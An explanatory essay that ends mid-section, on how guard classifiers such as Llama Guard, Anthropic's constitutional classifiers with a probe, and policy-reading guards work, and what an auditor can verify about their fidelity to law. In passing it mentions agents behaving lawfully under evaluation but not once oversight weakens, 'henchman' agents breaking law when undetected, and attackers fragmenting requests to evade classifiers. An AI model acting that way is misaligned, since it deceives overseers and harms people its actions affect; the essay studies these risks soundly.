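# Learned guard classifiers as legal guardrails: what an auditor can and cannot verify

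## What guard classifiers are and why their legibility matters in law

A guard classifier is a trained model that labels an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not allowed. It is separate from the model it monitors. Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are well-known examples. Much of the early work on such classifiers concerned dangerous or abusive content, but companies increasingly use them to check whether an AI system follows written rules on data protection, health privacy or finance.

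Every guard classifier starts from a policy, a written text that sets out what the classifier should flag. Anyone with a copy can read the policy, but training produces a neural network from it, in effect a very large table of numbers, which nobody can read in the same way. So an auditor who has to decide whether the classifier keeps an AI system within the law starts with a clear policy but doesn't yet know how closely the classifier follows it.

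### Law-following AI

Such checks matter more with AI agents, which act through a computer (sending email, moving files, spending money) instead of only writing text. Many of those actions would be crimes or torts if a person took them. In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person giving the orders wants them. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that is advantageous and unlikely to be noticed.

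In Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), "law-following AI" refers to a kind of agent, a policy proposal, and the research that supports them. The agent refuses illegal orders and will not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If told to win a contract, for example, it will not hack a rival bidder. The proposal is that the law should require this design in certain settings. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's group do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they care far more about criminal and constitutional law than about minor regulation.

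The usual alternative is to let people deploy agents freely and hold someone liable afterwards. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. O'Keefe and colleagues do not object to liability but doubt that it is enough. A capable agent's lawbreaking may be hard to detect, and its causal role may be hard to prove. Some companies will have too few assets to pay damages. Most importantly, governments have immunities that block many suits, so the case for a design requirement is strongest for agents that exercise state power.

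*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sketches how such a requirement might work in the United States. Congress could fund government AI agents on the condition that the government first prove, by a specified evaluation method, that they follow the law. Someone would then have to examine the evidence, which may well include a guard classifier.

Exactly what the evidence shows also matters because whoever controls an AI system's working test for legality controls, in practice, what the law means inside that system. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines a general who orders an AI-run army corps to secure the US Capitol and backs the order with a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The AI finds the memorandum's reasoning unsound. Deferring may help a coup, but refusing would put the AI's own legal judgment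 above that of an authoritative human body. Davidson argues that once AI systems refuse illegal orders, a great deal depends on how someone has turned "illegal" into a working test. The same is true on a smaller scale of a guard classifier in an insurance company, and the people affected by its decisions have an interest in knowing what its test is.

### Inside the model or around it

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several places where developers could build in a legal duty. Developers could change the texts a model learns from or the later training that shapes its conduct. They could also put the duty in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives when it runs, or restrict the model's tools and filter its inputs and outputs. For an auditor, the most important distinction is between a duty trained into the agent's own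 model and a separate check around it.

*ArGen* (2025) is an example of the first approach. It expresses policies as Python code and uses them to score a model during training, with the aim that the model internalises them. The code is readable, but only the trained model is later deployed, and the degree to which it has internalised the policies is unknown.

Relying only on the agent's own compliance would be rash. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models under identical conditions and found that compliance varied by 46 percentage points. Writing the rule into the system prompt was not enough by itself to make an agent comply. Hernandez Delgado (2025) also warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent may show "performative compliance", behaving lawfully under evaluation and differently once oversight weakens.

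A separate guard classifier avoids some of this. A tester can feed it cases without running the agent, and a company can keep it when replacing the agent. It also comes with a policy in ordinary language, so people often present it as the readable part of the system. Hernandez Delgado objects to the idea that law can govern AI agents as "code", arguing that systems built by deep learning are not code in the conventional sense and do not reduce to deterministic rules. She is writing about agents, but guard classifiers are also built by deep learning. A guard classifier is usually smaller than the agent and has a narrower task, which makes it easier to test but not obviously easier to read.

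Most guards for agents were also built for a different task than legal compliance. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) notes that existing guards mostly look for catastrophic safety risks, whereas compliance requires an agent's whole sequence of actions to conform to a particular set of rules. Plenty of unlawful conduct looks harmless. For example, keeping a customer's address in a database can be unlawful if a rule required its deletion by an earlier date.

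### A record kept for 400 days

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses such a case. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as the purpose of collecting it requires. Suppose a company turns this principle into a rule that staff and systems must delete personal data within 90 days, but it has kept one record for 400 days.

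A programmer can check for this with a single comparison that tests whether the number of days is greater than 90. A check written as ordinary program code like this is a coded rule. A guardrail of this sort is *explicit*, meaning that its operative rule is written down and the computer executes that same text. It is also *legible*, meaning that an outsider can use the text to predict its verdict on a new case and check the verdict afterwards. Someone who has never seen the company's systems can work out that a record of 89 days will pass and one of 91 will not. If the company lowers the limit to 60, a programmer changes one number and the verdicts change with it.

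A guard classifier instead learns from labelled cases what violations tend to look like, then scores a description of the 400-day record. The score will probably be high. The network may have in some way compared 400 with 90, or it may have ignored the 90 and given a high score because descriptions of long-forgotten customer records were nearly always labelled "violation" in training. Both explanations give the same verdict on this record, so an auditor can't tell from the verdict which is right.

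There may be no good reason to use a learned guard for this retention rule, since one line of code does better. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, lists retention limits, approval gates and access restrictions among the norms that translate relatively well into technical controls. Fairness and proportionality do not translate well, because they call for judgment in context. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, software can easily hold any order above 5,000 euros until a human approves it, but it can't use a crisp rule to decide whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly.

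Even the retention rule works only when the code has the right facts. If an agent pastes a customer's details into a new spreadsheet, the new file carries today's date, so it passes the comparison. The GDPR principle itself contains no number and depends on what is necessary. O'Keefe and colleagues criticise earlier legal scholarship for assuming that a computer can follow only laws that someone has translated into code, since current AI systems can already reason about laws in natural language with some reliability. A learned guard might therefore handle cases that coded rules cannot. The 400-day record is a useful example because everybody already knows the right answer.

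Explicitness and legibility are separate properties. A tax program of a hundred thousand lines is explicit, but few outsiders could predict what it will do with an unusual return. A guard classifier is not explicit, but it could still be legible if its verdicts followed the written policy closely enough for an outsider to predict them by reading the policy, much as a lawyer predicts a judge's rulings. Whether a given guard does this is an empirical question that reading the policy cannot settle.

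Because a learned guard can depart from its policy, an auditor needs terms for its errors. The *threshold* is the score above which the guard blocks or flags a case. *Recall* is the share of real violations that it flags; the rest are misses. The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and it depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose a company holds 10,000 records, of which 100 are overdue for deletion. A guard with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent flags 90 of the overdue records and 198 of the 9,900 permitted ones. Its precision is 90 out of 288, or about 31 percent, even though its recall is high and its false positive rate is low.

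### From the law to the running system

Six links connect the GDPR to the moment when software stops an agent from keeping the record, or fails to.

| Link | In the retention example | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The GDPR's limit on storing personal data | The full text, with court decisions and official guidance |
| Policy | "Delete personal data within 90 days" | The full text, if the company shares it |
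| Labelled examples | Descriptions of cases, each marked as a violation or as permitted | Any single case, if the company gives access; the whole set only by sampling |
| Trained weights | The numbers that training produced | The numbers, but no statement about 90 days |
| Threshold | One number, say 0.8 | The number, but not how many errors it leads to |
| Running system | The installed classifier, what it receives, and what happens after a flag | The surrounding code, the settings and whatever logs exist |

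At each step, somebody makes a choice that the previous step left open. A lawyer decided that "necessary" meant 90 days. The people labelling cases had to decide how to label a record the company was keeping for a pending lawsuit, a situation the policy may not mention. These choices leave some trace in writing, so an auditor can challenge them.

A guard model's weights are numbers, also called parameters, and contain no readable text. The guard models that Sadhu and colleagues examined have roughly one to eight billion parameters, and no single one holds the deletion deadline. This problem is separate from secrecy. Kolt and colleagues complain that key choices in building AI systems, including safety filters, are often opaque, and that for the leading proprietary systems only a few people, such as company employees, can see everything that shaped a model. A legislature can reduce that secrecy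 by ordering disclosure, but an auditor who received the weights could run the model and still be unable to read its rules in them. Llama Guard's weights are already available to download, and its users still have to test it to find out what it does.

The threshold, by contrast, is easy to read but means little on its own, because a score of 0.8 may be rare in one line of business and common in another. The running system also produces records that an auditor can read. Koch asks whether a third party could later establish which policy fired, whether the declared guardrail ran, and which person or service owned the decision. Good logs can answer much of this. They show that the guard flagged the 400-day record at a certain time, but not that it did so because of the 90-day limit.

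### Two views of the readable text

On one view, a separate classifier with a published policy makes the guardrail open to inspection. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) apply this idea in *Policy-as-Prompt*, with a system that extracts security rules from a company's design documents and arranges them in a tree with links to the sources. The system then turns the tree into a plain-language prompt for a language model acting as the guard. Security engineers read the prompt and approve it, reject it or ask for changes. The guard gives a short justification with each verdict, and the system keeps an audit log. Kholkar and Ahuja call the result verifiable and treat the policies as executable prompts.

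An outsider can criticise a written policy before anyone relies on it, compare this year's version with last year's, and find out who approved a change. None of that is possible when a company only assures its customers that the agent has good values. Fixed lists of categories can also have a basis in law. Kolt and colleagues note that Llama Guard's hazard categories draw on legal ones such as violent crime, defamation and intellectual property. The case for a written policy doesn't require a perfect guard. Kholkar and Ahuja present theirs as a first line of defence that passes doubtful cases to people.

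The other view is that the readable text does not determine the guard's decision. Sadhu and colleagues report that a guard which correctly flags the 400-day record still flags it after they delete the 90-day rule or replace it with an unrelated one. They call this rule blindness and conclude that such a detector gives only the appearance of assurance about any specific rule. Some guards never receive the rule because developers fixed their categories in training, so the result is hardly surprising for them. It is more troubling for a guard that is given the rule. The finding is limited to detectors that answer in a single pass, and step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem in the same study.

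The sceptics can find some support in Kholkar and Ahuja's figures. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, their guards classified between 68 and 73 percent of test cases correctly. The better models released since then would presumably improve on that. Still, the guard worked from the same text as the engineers and got more than a quarter of cases wrong. An "executable" prompt is therefore not executable in the way the one-line comparison is. The computer runs the language model, and the policy is one of the things that influence the model's output.

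Both sides accept that an auditor can read the policy, and a sceptic has no reason to deny that publishing it makes the people who wrote it more accountable. They disagree about whether reading it tells anyone what the guard will do. The evidence so far favours the sceptics for fast, single-pass guards, but is less settled for guards that reason at length. In the retention example, if the policy's limit is raised from 90 days to 500 and the record is left unchanged, keeping it for 400 days now complies, and the coded rule allows it once its number is updated. If the guard classifier still flags the record, its original flag did not depend on the 90-day limit.

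## How a written policy becomes a trained classifier

Raising the retention limit from 90 days to 500 takes one edit to the policy, but whether the edit affects the guard classifier depends on how its developers built it. Some developers use the policy only to produce training examples, so a later edit has no effect until they retrain the classifier. Others build a classifier that receives the policy text along with every case. The best-known guards use one of three constructions, and an auditor needs to know which one before deciding which documents to request.

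### Llama Guard and its categories

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) starts with a taxonomy, which is a policy written as a list of categories. The six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A short paragraph under each heading explains what counts, sometimes quite specifically. For example, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive.

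An auditor would naturally start with the taxonomy, which is public, but applying it takes considerable judgment. For example, the criminal planning category covers statements that "could help people" carry out a crime, and a one-paragraph definition can't settle whether an account of how burglars choose houses helps burglars or homeowners.

People settled such questions by labelling examples. Inan's team took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected and used one of Meta's models to write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, then marked each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category. The team kept a quarter of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs for testing. Coverage was very uneven, which the taxonomy doesn't show. Criminal planning accounts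 for 3,915 of the messages and suicide and self-harm for only 89, which leaves about 67 for training.

The labelled pairs are thus more informative than the written policy, but harder to get. Meta published the trained weights, but an auditor would have to ask for the examples. Even with all of them, the auditor would learn only how the red team decided 13,997 cases and would still have to guess how it would decide a new one.

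The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which means they trained the existing language model further on a narrower task. This took 500 steps, roughly one pass through the data. Each training example contained the list of categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's reply, the conversation, and the required answer format. The answer is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories.

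Llama Guard's score is the probability that the first token of its answer will be "unsafe". Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a language model computes a probability for every possible token before it produces each one. The category code appears only on the second line, after the score is fixed. An auditor who finds the code for criminal planning in a log should not treat it as a step toward the verdict, because the score would have been the same if the model had stopped after the first line.

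Llama Guard receives the category descriptions as part of its input, but it may not simply apply them. Inan and colleagues tried to train it to consider only the categories listed in the input. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". They also reported some success with new categories written into the input without further training. But every deletion involved one of the same six categories, so fine-tuning trained the model to ignore familiar categories, not to apply unfamiliar ones. For this reason, Llama Guard is usually classed as a fixed-taxonomy guard, meaning a guard classifier whose categories its developers set in training.

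Later versions of Llama Guard kept the design and added categories. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the third version, lists 14. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added one for abuse of tools that run code. The training set combined the original English examples with further human-written and machine-generated ones, and the model covers eight languages. The score is still the probability of the first token. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, keeps the MLCommons taxonomy and, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, merges the earlier text and image models into one. In August 2026, it was still the Llama Guard version that Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the model card of a competing guard, included in its comparison tables.

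None of the 14 categories covers the record that a company has kept for 400 days. The privacy category covers replies containing sensitive personal information that could undermine someone's security, which does not describe an old record in the company's own database. To add the retention rule properly, someone would have to write a new category, collect and label suitable records, and fine-tune the model again. Later changing the limit from 90 days to 500 would mean relabelling every example between the two limits and repeating the training.

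Relabelling would not fix categories that require the classifier to check facts. Llama Guard 3 defines defamation as a reply that is "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation, but the model cannot verify whether a reply is true. Meta acknowledges that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, and recommends more complex systems where mistakes in these categories would be serious.

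### Examples written from a constitution

Labelling thousands of conversations by hand for every new rule is slow, so Anthropic instead had language models write the examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call their policy a constitution. It lists categories of forbidden and permitted content in ordinary language. In their example on chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. To block fewer harmless requests, the team expanded the permitted list, among other changes.

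To turn the constitution into training data, the team used a model that Anthropic had trained to help even with harmful requests. This model generated queries in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team expanded this data by translating and paraphrasing it and by wrapping it in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A third model generated new attacks, and contractors supplied harmless material. The team then fine-tuned two classifiers from Claude models, one for what users send and one for the guarded model's replies.

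The input classifier works much like Llama Guard. The output classifier has a harder job, since it has to act while the reply is still appearing. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and once an estimate passes the threshold the system stops the reply. In training, each example carries one label for the whole reply, and the classifier learns to predict that label from every opening stretch of it. As training goes on, the score for a given stretch gradually becomes the highest estimate so far:

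score after *t* tokens = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

where pₜ is the estimate at token *t*. This matches how the system behaves in use, because it cannot take back a decision to stop. The log can therefore show the exact word at which a reply ended, but it does not show which category of the constitution was responsible.

Sharma and colleagues claim that anyone can interpret the classifiers' intended behaviour by examining the categories. This is fair if "intended" means what the developers wanted, which an auditor can learn from the constitution. But the classifier learned from the examples, so its actual behaviour may differ.

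Suppose a constitution forbids keeping personal data beyond 90 days and permits keeping it for a shorter time or for a pending lawsuit. A model told to write violations may well produce obvious ones, such as a customer list kept for six years. If hardly any examples fall between 60 and 120 days, the classifier has little data from which to learn the 90-day limit. The constitution's text doesn't show how the examples are distributed, so the auditor should ask for the generated examples and the instructions that produced them, and count how many examples lie close to the limit.

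A company may be reluctant to hand these over. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their method to protect the system, which is reasonable when the subject is chemical weapons. That reason is much weaker for a retention rule, though I expect some companies to give it anyway.

Training can also add rules that are not in the written policy. Sharma's team trained the input classifier to block messages that try to set up a coded form of communication or otherwise disguise the reply, and they describe this as an addition to the data from the constitution and the automated attacks. The precaution is sensible, but a user whose harmless cipher puzzle gets blocked might find nothing in the list of chemical categories that explains why.

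The team set the thresholds separately, by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and choosing the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongful blocking below fixed limits on public sets of user queries. Those limits reflect a judgment about how much inconvenience is acceptable, and an auditor will find them in the calibration records if the company kept any.

Changing a clause is quicker with a constitution than with Llama Guard. Someone edits the constitution, the models write new examples, and the team retrains the classifier. But the old classifier keeps enforcing what it learned from the old text until the company installs the new one.

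### A probe in front of the classifier

Anthropic redesigned the system in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could split a request into harmless-looking fragments, or get the model to reply in disguised wording that made no sense without the question. To counter this, the team used an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This should suit legal rules as well, since whether a list of customers' names breaches a rule may depend on the request it answers. Running such a classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so the team looked for a first check that needed less.

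They settled on a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being watched. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes at each of its layers while it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations at the current token, taken from all the layers, and the w's and b are numbers fixed in training. A standard function then converts z, known as a logit, into a probability. A logit of zero corresponds to 50 percent, and positive logits to more. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the example Cunningham and colleagues use to illustrate the computation required, the probe would have 188,416 weights, far fewer than a language model has. Because the guarded model computes its activations anyway, the probe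 adds almost no computation. In training, the team averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd token would not trigger the probe.

The probe scores every exchange while the reply is being written. When its score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month's trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent. The system then combines the two logits:

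final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1. The final logit is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, or about a 66 percent probability that the exchange is harmful. The classifier alone would give 27 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the system blocks the exchange even though the classifier, the only component that takes the text as input, scored it as probably harmless.

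For the other 94.5 percent of traffic, a low probe score is enough to let the exchange through, and no classifier processes it.

The activations the probe reads do not correspond to clauses of the constitution, so an auditor could not match any activation or weight to a category such as "purifying restricted chemicals." The probe's connection to the written text is also indirect. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained it on graded scores from another constitutional classifier, although they found that ordinary labels worked about as well. With graded scores, the constitution shaped the examples used to train that classifier, whose scores then shaped the probe. The mixture weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are also an engineering choice. In the experiments that led up to the final system, the team picked the mixture that let the fewest attacks through.

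There is still a good case for the design, because the probe and the exchange classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the team's tests, the combination stopped more attacks than either did alone. A company worried mainly about attackers should probably accept the loss of readability.

An auditor cannot test a probe without running the model it monitors, because the probe's weights apply only to that model's activations. A company that replaces the model therefore needs a new probe. The auditor should ask for the versions of both the probe and the guarded model, along with the escalation threshold and the two mixing weights.

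### Policies supplied at run time

A policy-reading guard receives the policy text along with each case. The best-known example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 as two open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with the traditional classifier, which "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples. The model is also a reasoning guard, meaning a policy-reading guard that writes out steps of reasoning before it gives a verdict.

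An operator can change the retention rule by replacing "90" with "500" in the policy text, and the change can affect the next verdict. But anyone with access to that text can also change the rule in a minute and change it back before the audit. The auditor therefore needs a dated history of the policy text, which mattered less when every change required a training run.

Training still affects how gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy. OpenAI describes the model as an open version of its internal tool Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The weights therefore reflect how those experts read policies. An auditor could ask which policies the experts worked from and whether any resembled a legal rule.

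The text given to the model may also differ from the policy that the company's lawyers approved. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of about 400 to 600 tokens, or perhaps 300 to 450 words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. It also advises authors to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually" and to state which rule wins when two conflict. Somebody therefore has to condense the legal text, which will remove many of its qualifications. ROOST and OpenAI also found that putting several policies into one prompt lowers accuracy slightly, so how well the guard applies the retention rule may depend on which unrelated rules the operator has included. The auditor should ask for the complete prompt exactly as the model receives it.

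Reasoning takes time and computing power, and two more recent guards do without it. Zentropi, which makes content-labelling tools, trained its CoPE models to give a one-token answer under any policy the user supplies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) calls the method contradictory example training. It targets the rule blindness that Sadhu and colleagues later reported.

Training shows the model the same post under policies that disagree. A narrow policy on hate speech might forbid only threats of violence against a few groups, while a broad one also forbids minor slights against many. A post containing a slight is allowed under the narrow policy but violates the broad one, so a model that looks only at the post will get one of the two cases wrong. Some subjects had 15 to 25 variants of a single policy, a few of which differed only in whether one group was on the protected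 list.

Training the classifier requires a very large number of labels. To keep costs down, the team used a labelling tool built on GPT-4. They wrote a policy, had a language model reword it, and used the tool to label the same posts under both wordings. People then reviewed the posts whose labels differed, and the team revised the policy and repeated the process until the labels agreed closely. This is a good way to find ambiguous wording, but if the tool made the same mistake under both wordings, the labels matched and the post was left out of this review.

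The training policies also avoid criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on facts outside the text, because Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted different readers to apply each policy identically. The policies cover seven subjects, ranging from hate speech to drug sales. Law relies heavily on both intentions and outside facts. The GDPR's storage rule, for example, depends on the purpose for which a company collected the data. The model may still apply such rules well, but its training gives no particular reason to expect it.

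The current version, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, dates from May 2026. According to its model card, it accepts up to 256,000 tokens of policy and content together, answers "1" if the content meets the criteria and "0" if it doesn't, and is not yet optimised for agents. The card also says that customers moving from the older model should recalibrate their thresholds and may need to rephrase their policies, because the wording that worked best for the old model may not be best for the new one. If a policy has to be rewritten to keep its effect after an upgrade, its text alone does not determine what the guard will do, and an auditor should not apply conclusions about one version to the next.

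Mistral, a French AI company, released Shieldstral in August 2026. As Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the operator writes the policy as a yes/no question and adds an instruction about context and strictness, followed by the content. The 3-billion-parameter model computes a logit for "yes" and another for "no", and the score is

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

With logits of 2 and 1, the score is about 0.73, which exceeds the default threshold of 0.5. Mistral advises users to ask about one policy at a time. The question "Has the company kept this record for more than 90 days?" suits such a system. "Has the company kept this record for longer than necessary?" also has the right form, but it leaves the meaning of "necessary" to the model.

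The *Shieldstral* technical report (2026) describes about 54.1 million training samples. Most come from public datasets with conflicting categories and labelling practices, which the developers converted into the same question format. They then used a language model to write pairs that separate neighbouring categories. For example, a text that encourages arson gets "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about a closely related category that it doesn't violate. This trains the model to tell one question from another, whereas CoPE's training also varies how strict a policy is on the same subject.

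Shieldstral handles strictness through the instruction, but the instruction's wording is less informative than it looks. The developers paired strict instructions with jailbreak data and lenient ones with data on reply quality, so the effect of "strict" depends on how the datasets' creators had labelled them. An operator who writes "apply a strict standard" is invoking a standard that exists only as a pattern in the data. The numerical threshold then adjusts the result a second time.

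The test of how well Shieldstral adapts to new policies is also of limited use to a lawyer. Its designers chose "concrete, operational definitions rather than abstract legal terms" for the categories. This makes the test cleaner, but an auditor would most like to know how the classifier handles the abstract legal terms.

### What the makers promise an auditor

The makers differ in how much they claim about auditing. OpenAI says that developers can review the model's reasoning to see how it reaches its decisions. In the user guide, ROOST and OpenAI go further and present the written reasoning as critical for teams that need to audit why the model made a decision. An operator can also have the model cite the numbers of the rules it applied. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that labelling from an explicit policy can make the criteria transparent and so increase accountability, but they concede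 that CoPE does not yet explain its verdicts. ROOST notes that CoPE-B-A4B has no internal reasoning chain. In its announcement, Mistral promotes Shieldstral for its adaptability and small size and makes no comparable claim about auditing.

When a guard reads the policy alongside each case, an auditor can obtain the exact text it was given, change one clause, and run the case again. The same experiment on a classifier built from a constitution requires retraining. Because gpt-oss-safeguard, the text-only CoPE-B-A4B and Shieldstral have open weights, an auditor can also run a private copy of any of them and test thousands of altered policies without asking anyone's permission. However, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, which also handles images and video, is proprietary and requires a commercial licence.

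*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, warns that a guard may not follow a new policy placed in its prompt, because guards often learn a shortcut from surface patterns to fixed labels. The team trained its own guard on examples whose labels changed with the active rules. On tests with changing rules, the guard was about 74 percent accurate in its slow, reasoning mode, compared with 65 percent for a general-purpose model. The training evidently helped, but the guard still got roughly a quarter of the verdicts wrong.

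Written reasoning gives an auditor more evidence, provided the operator keeps more than the final answer. gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning in one channel and its answer in another. The user guide suggests asking for a decision followed by a short justification, and its sample output gives the verdict before the rationale. A company that stores only this output has kept an explanation written after the decision. The auditor should also ask for the reasoning channel, and will still need tests to find out whether the rule cited there affected the decision.

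The policy-reading guard may not receive every case. OpenAI reports that it uses smaller, faster classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner, and the user guide suggests a similar arrangement for gpt-oss-safeguard. This is sensible because reasoning about every message would be slow and expensive. But if the small classifier fails to flag the 400-day record, the guard never checks it against the policy. An auditor who asks only about the reasoning guard sees the most readable part of the system, but most cases may never reach that part.

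| Construction | Where the policy sits | What changing a clause requires | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-taxonomy guard (Llama Guard) | In the category text and the labels people gave to examples; after training, in the weights | New or revised labels and further fine-tuning; editing the category text in the input may have some effect, but needs testing | The public categories and weights; the labelled examples if Meta shares them |
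| Constitutional classifier, including the 2026 version with a probe | In the constitution, then in the generated examples; after training, in the weights of the classifier and the probe | An edited constitution, new examples and retraining | The constitution; the examples, calibration records and mixing weights if the company shares them |
| Policy-reading guard (gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE-B-A4B, Shieldstral) | In the text supplied with each case; the way of reading it is in the weights | An edit to the text, then a test of whether verdicts change as they should | The exact prompt and its history if the operator keeps them; the open weights; written reasoning for gpt-oss-safeguard only |

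## Comparing the written policy with the law it stands for

An auditor who has the policy can compare it with the law before running the classifier. The comparison requires only the two texts and someone who knows the law, not the classifier's weights or training data. It makes sense to do this first, because even a guard classifier that followed its policy perfectly would let an agent break the law if the policy left out something the law requires.

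### "Non-Violent Crimes" and the offence of fraud

Meta defines Llama Guard 3's "Non-Violent Crimes" category as replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes, and gives examples under six headings, from labour trafficking to hacking. Fraud appears as a single word in brackets, alongside scams and money laundering.

English law requires more. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by false representation if they make an untrue or misleading statement, know that it is or might be untrue or misleading, act dishonestly, and intend to make a gain or expose someone else to a loss. Nobody has to believe the statement or lose money.

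Suppose an agent sells used cars for a dealer and emails a buyer, "This car has had one owner." If the car has had three and the dealer knows it, this is probably fraud. If the dealer relied on an incorrect registration document, it isn't. The email is the same in both cases, so it's impossible to tell them apart from the email alone.

The email also fits the category badly. The words "enable, encourage or endorse" mainly describe talk that helps or praises crime, whereas the email is itself the fraud if the dealer is lying. The category may also cover lawful text. A bank's leaflet on how invoice scams work might help a scammer, and so arguably "enables" fraud, but the bank commits no offence by printing it. The closest English counterpart to "enable, encourage" is a separate offence of encouraging or assisting crime, under the Serious Crime Act 2007, which has its own mental element and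 a defence for people who acted reasonably. Merely endorsing fraud, say by praising a famous swindler, is not normally a crime.

| What decides the case | Fraud by false representation | Llama Guard 3's category |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making an untrue or misleading statement | A reply that enables, encourages or endorses a crime |
| Knowledge | Knowing that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading | No mention |
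| Purpose | Intending a gain or a loss, in money or other property | No mention |
| Dishonesty | Falling short of the standards of ordinary decent people | No mention |
| Territory | England, Wales and Northern Ireland | No mention |

Adding the word "knowingly" to the policy would not achieve much by itself, because a classifier that receives only the email has no evidence of what anyone knew. The operator would also have to supply the car's registration history and decide whether the knowledge that counts is the dealer's or whatever the agent had on file. Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. Recent laws on frontier AI models in California and New York partly avoid this problem by referring to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. That works reasonably well for the outward act, but for fraud somebody still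 has to decide what the imagined human knew and wanted. An auditor should look for that decision in the policy.

### Exceptions, defences and borders

The same category gives "creating or using regulated substances" as an example of drug crime, but a patient taking prescribed morphine uses a regulated substance lawfully. English law has no general offence of using controlled drugs. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 mostly targets possession, production and supply. It exempts people with a prescription, and it gives a defence to someone who takes a drug from another person to hand it to the police. A classifier might well allow all these cases because it learned ordinary ideas about medicine in training, but its verdict would then be based on that training rather than on the written category.

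Adults can legally grow cannabis at home in Colorado but not in England. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply to an AI system, including where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. They also ask who has the authority to choose among them. Llama Guard 3's definitions don't specify which place's law applies. The language of a message is a poor guide to jurisdiction, since a message in Spanish may come from Madrid, Bogotá or Miami.

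The defamation category covers only "verifiably false" replies about a living person. In an English libel case, the defendant generally has to prove that the statement was true, so a damaging rumour that nobody can prove or disprove may be unlawful in England and still fall outside the category. The category also excludes false statements about companies, which can sue for libel too. It also leaves out protections that the law gives speakers. English law has defences for honest opinion and for publication in the public interest, and American law requires public officials to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

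Meta built the model to classify content for safety, and a platform may sensibly want to block more than the law forbids, so none of this is much of a criticism of Meta. It is a problem when a company tells an auditor that a guard with such a taxonomy keeps its agent within the criminal law, because the taxonomy uses the names of offences but leaves out most of what a court would have to decide.

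### How far readers disagree about one rule

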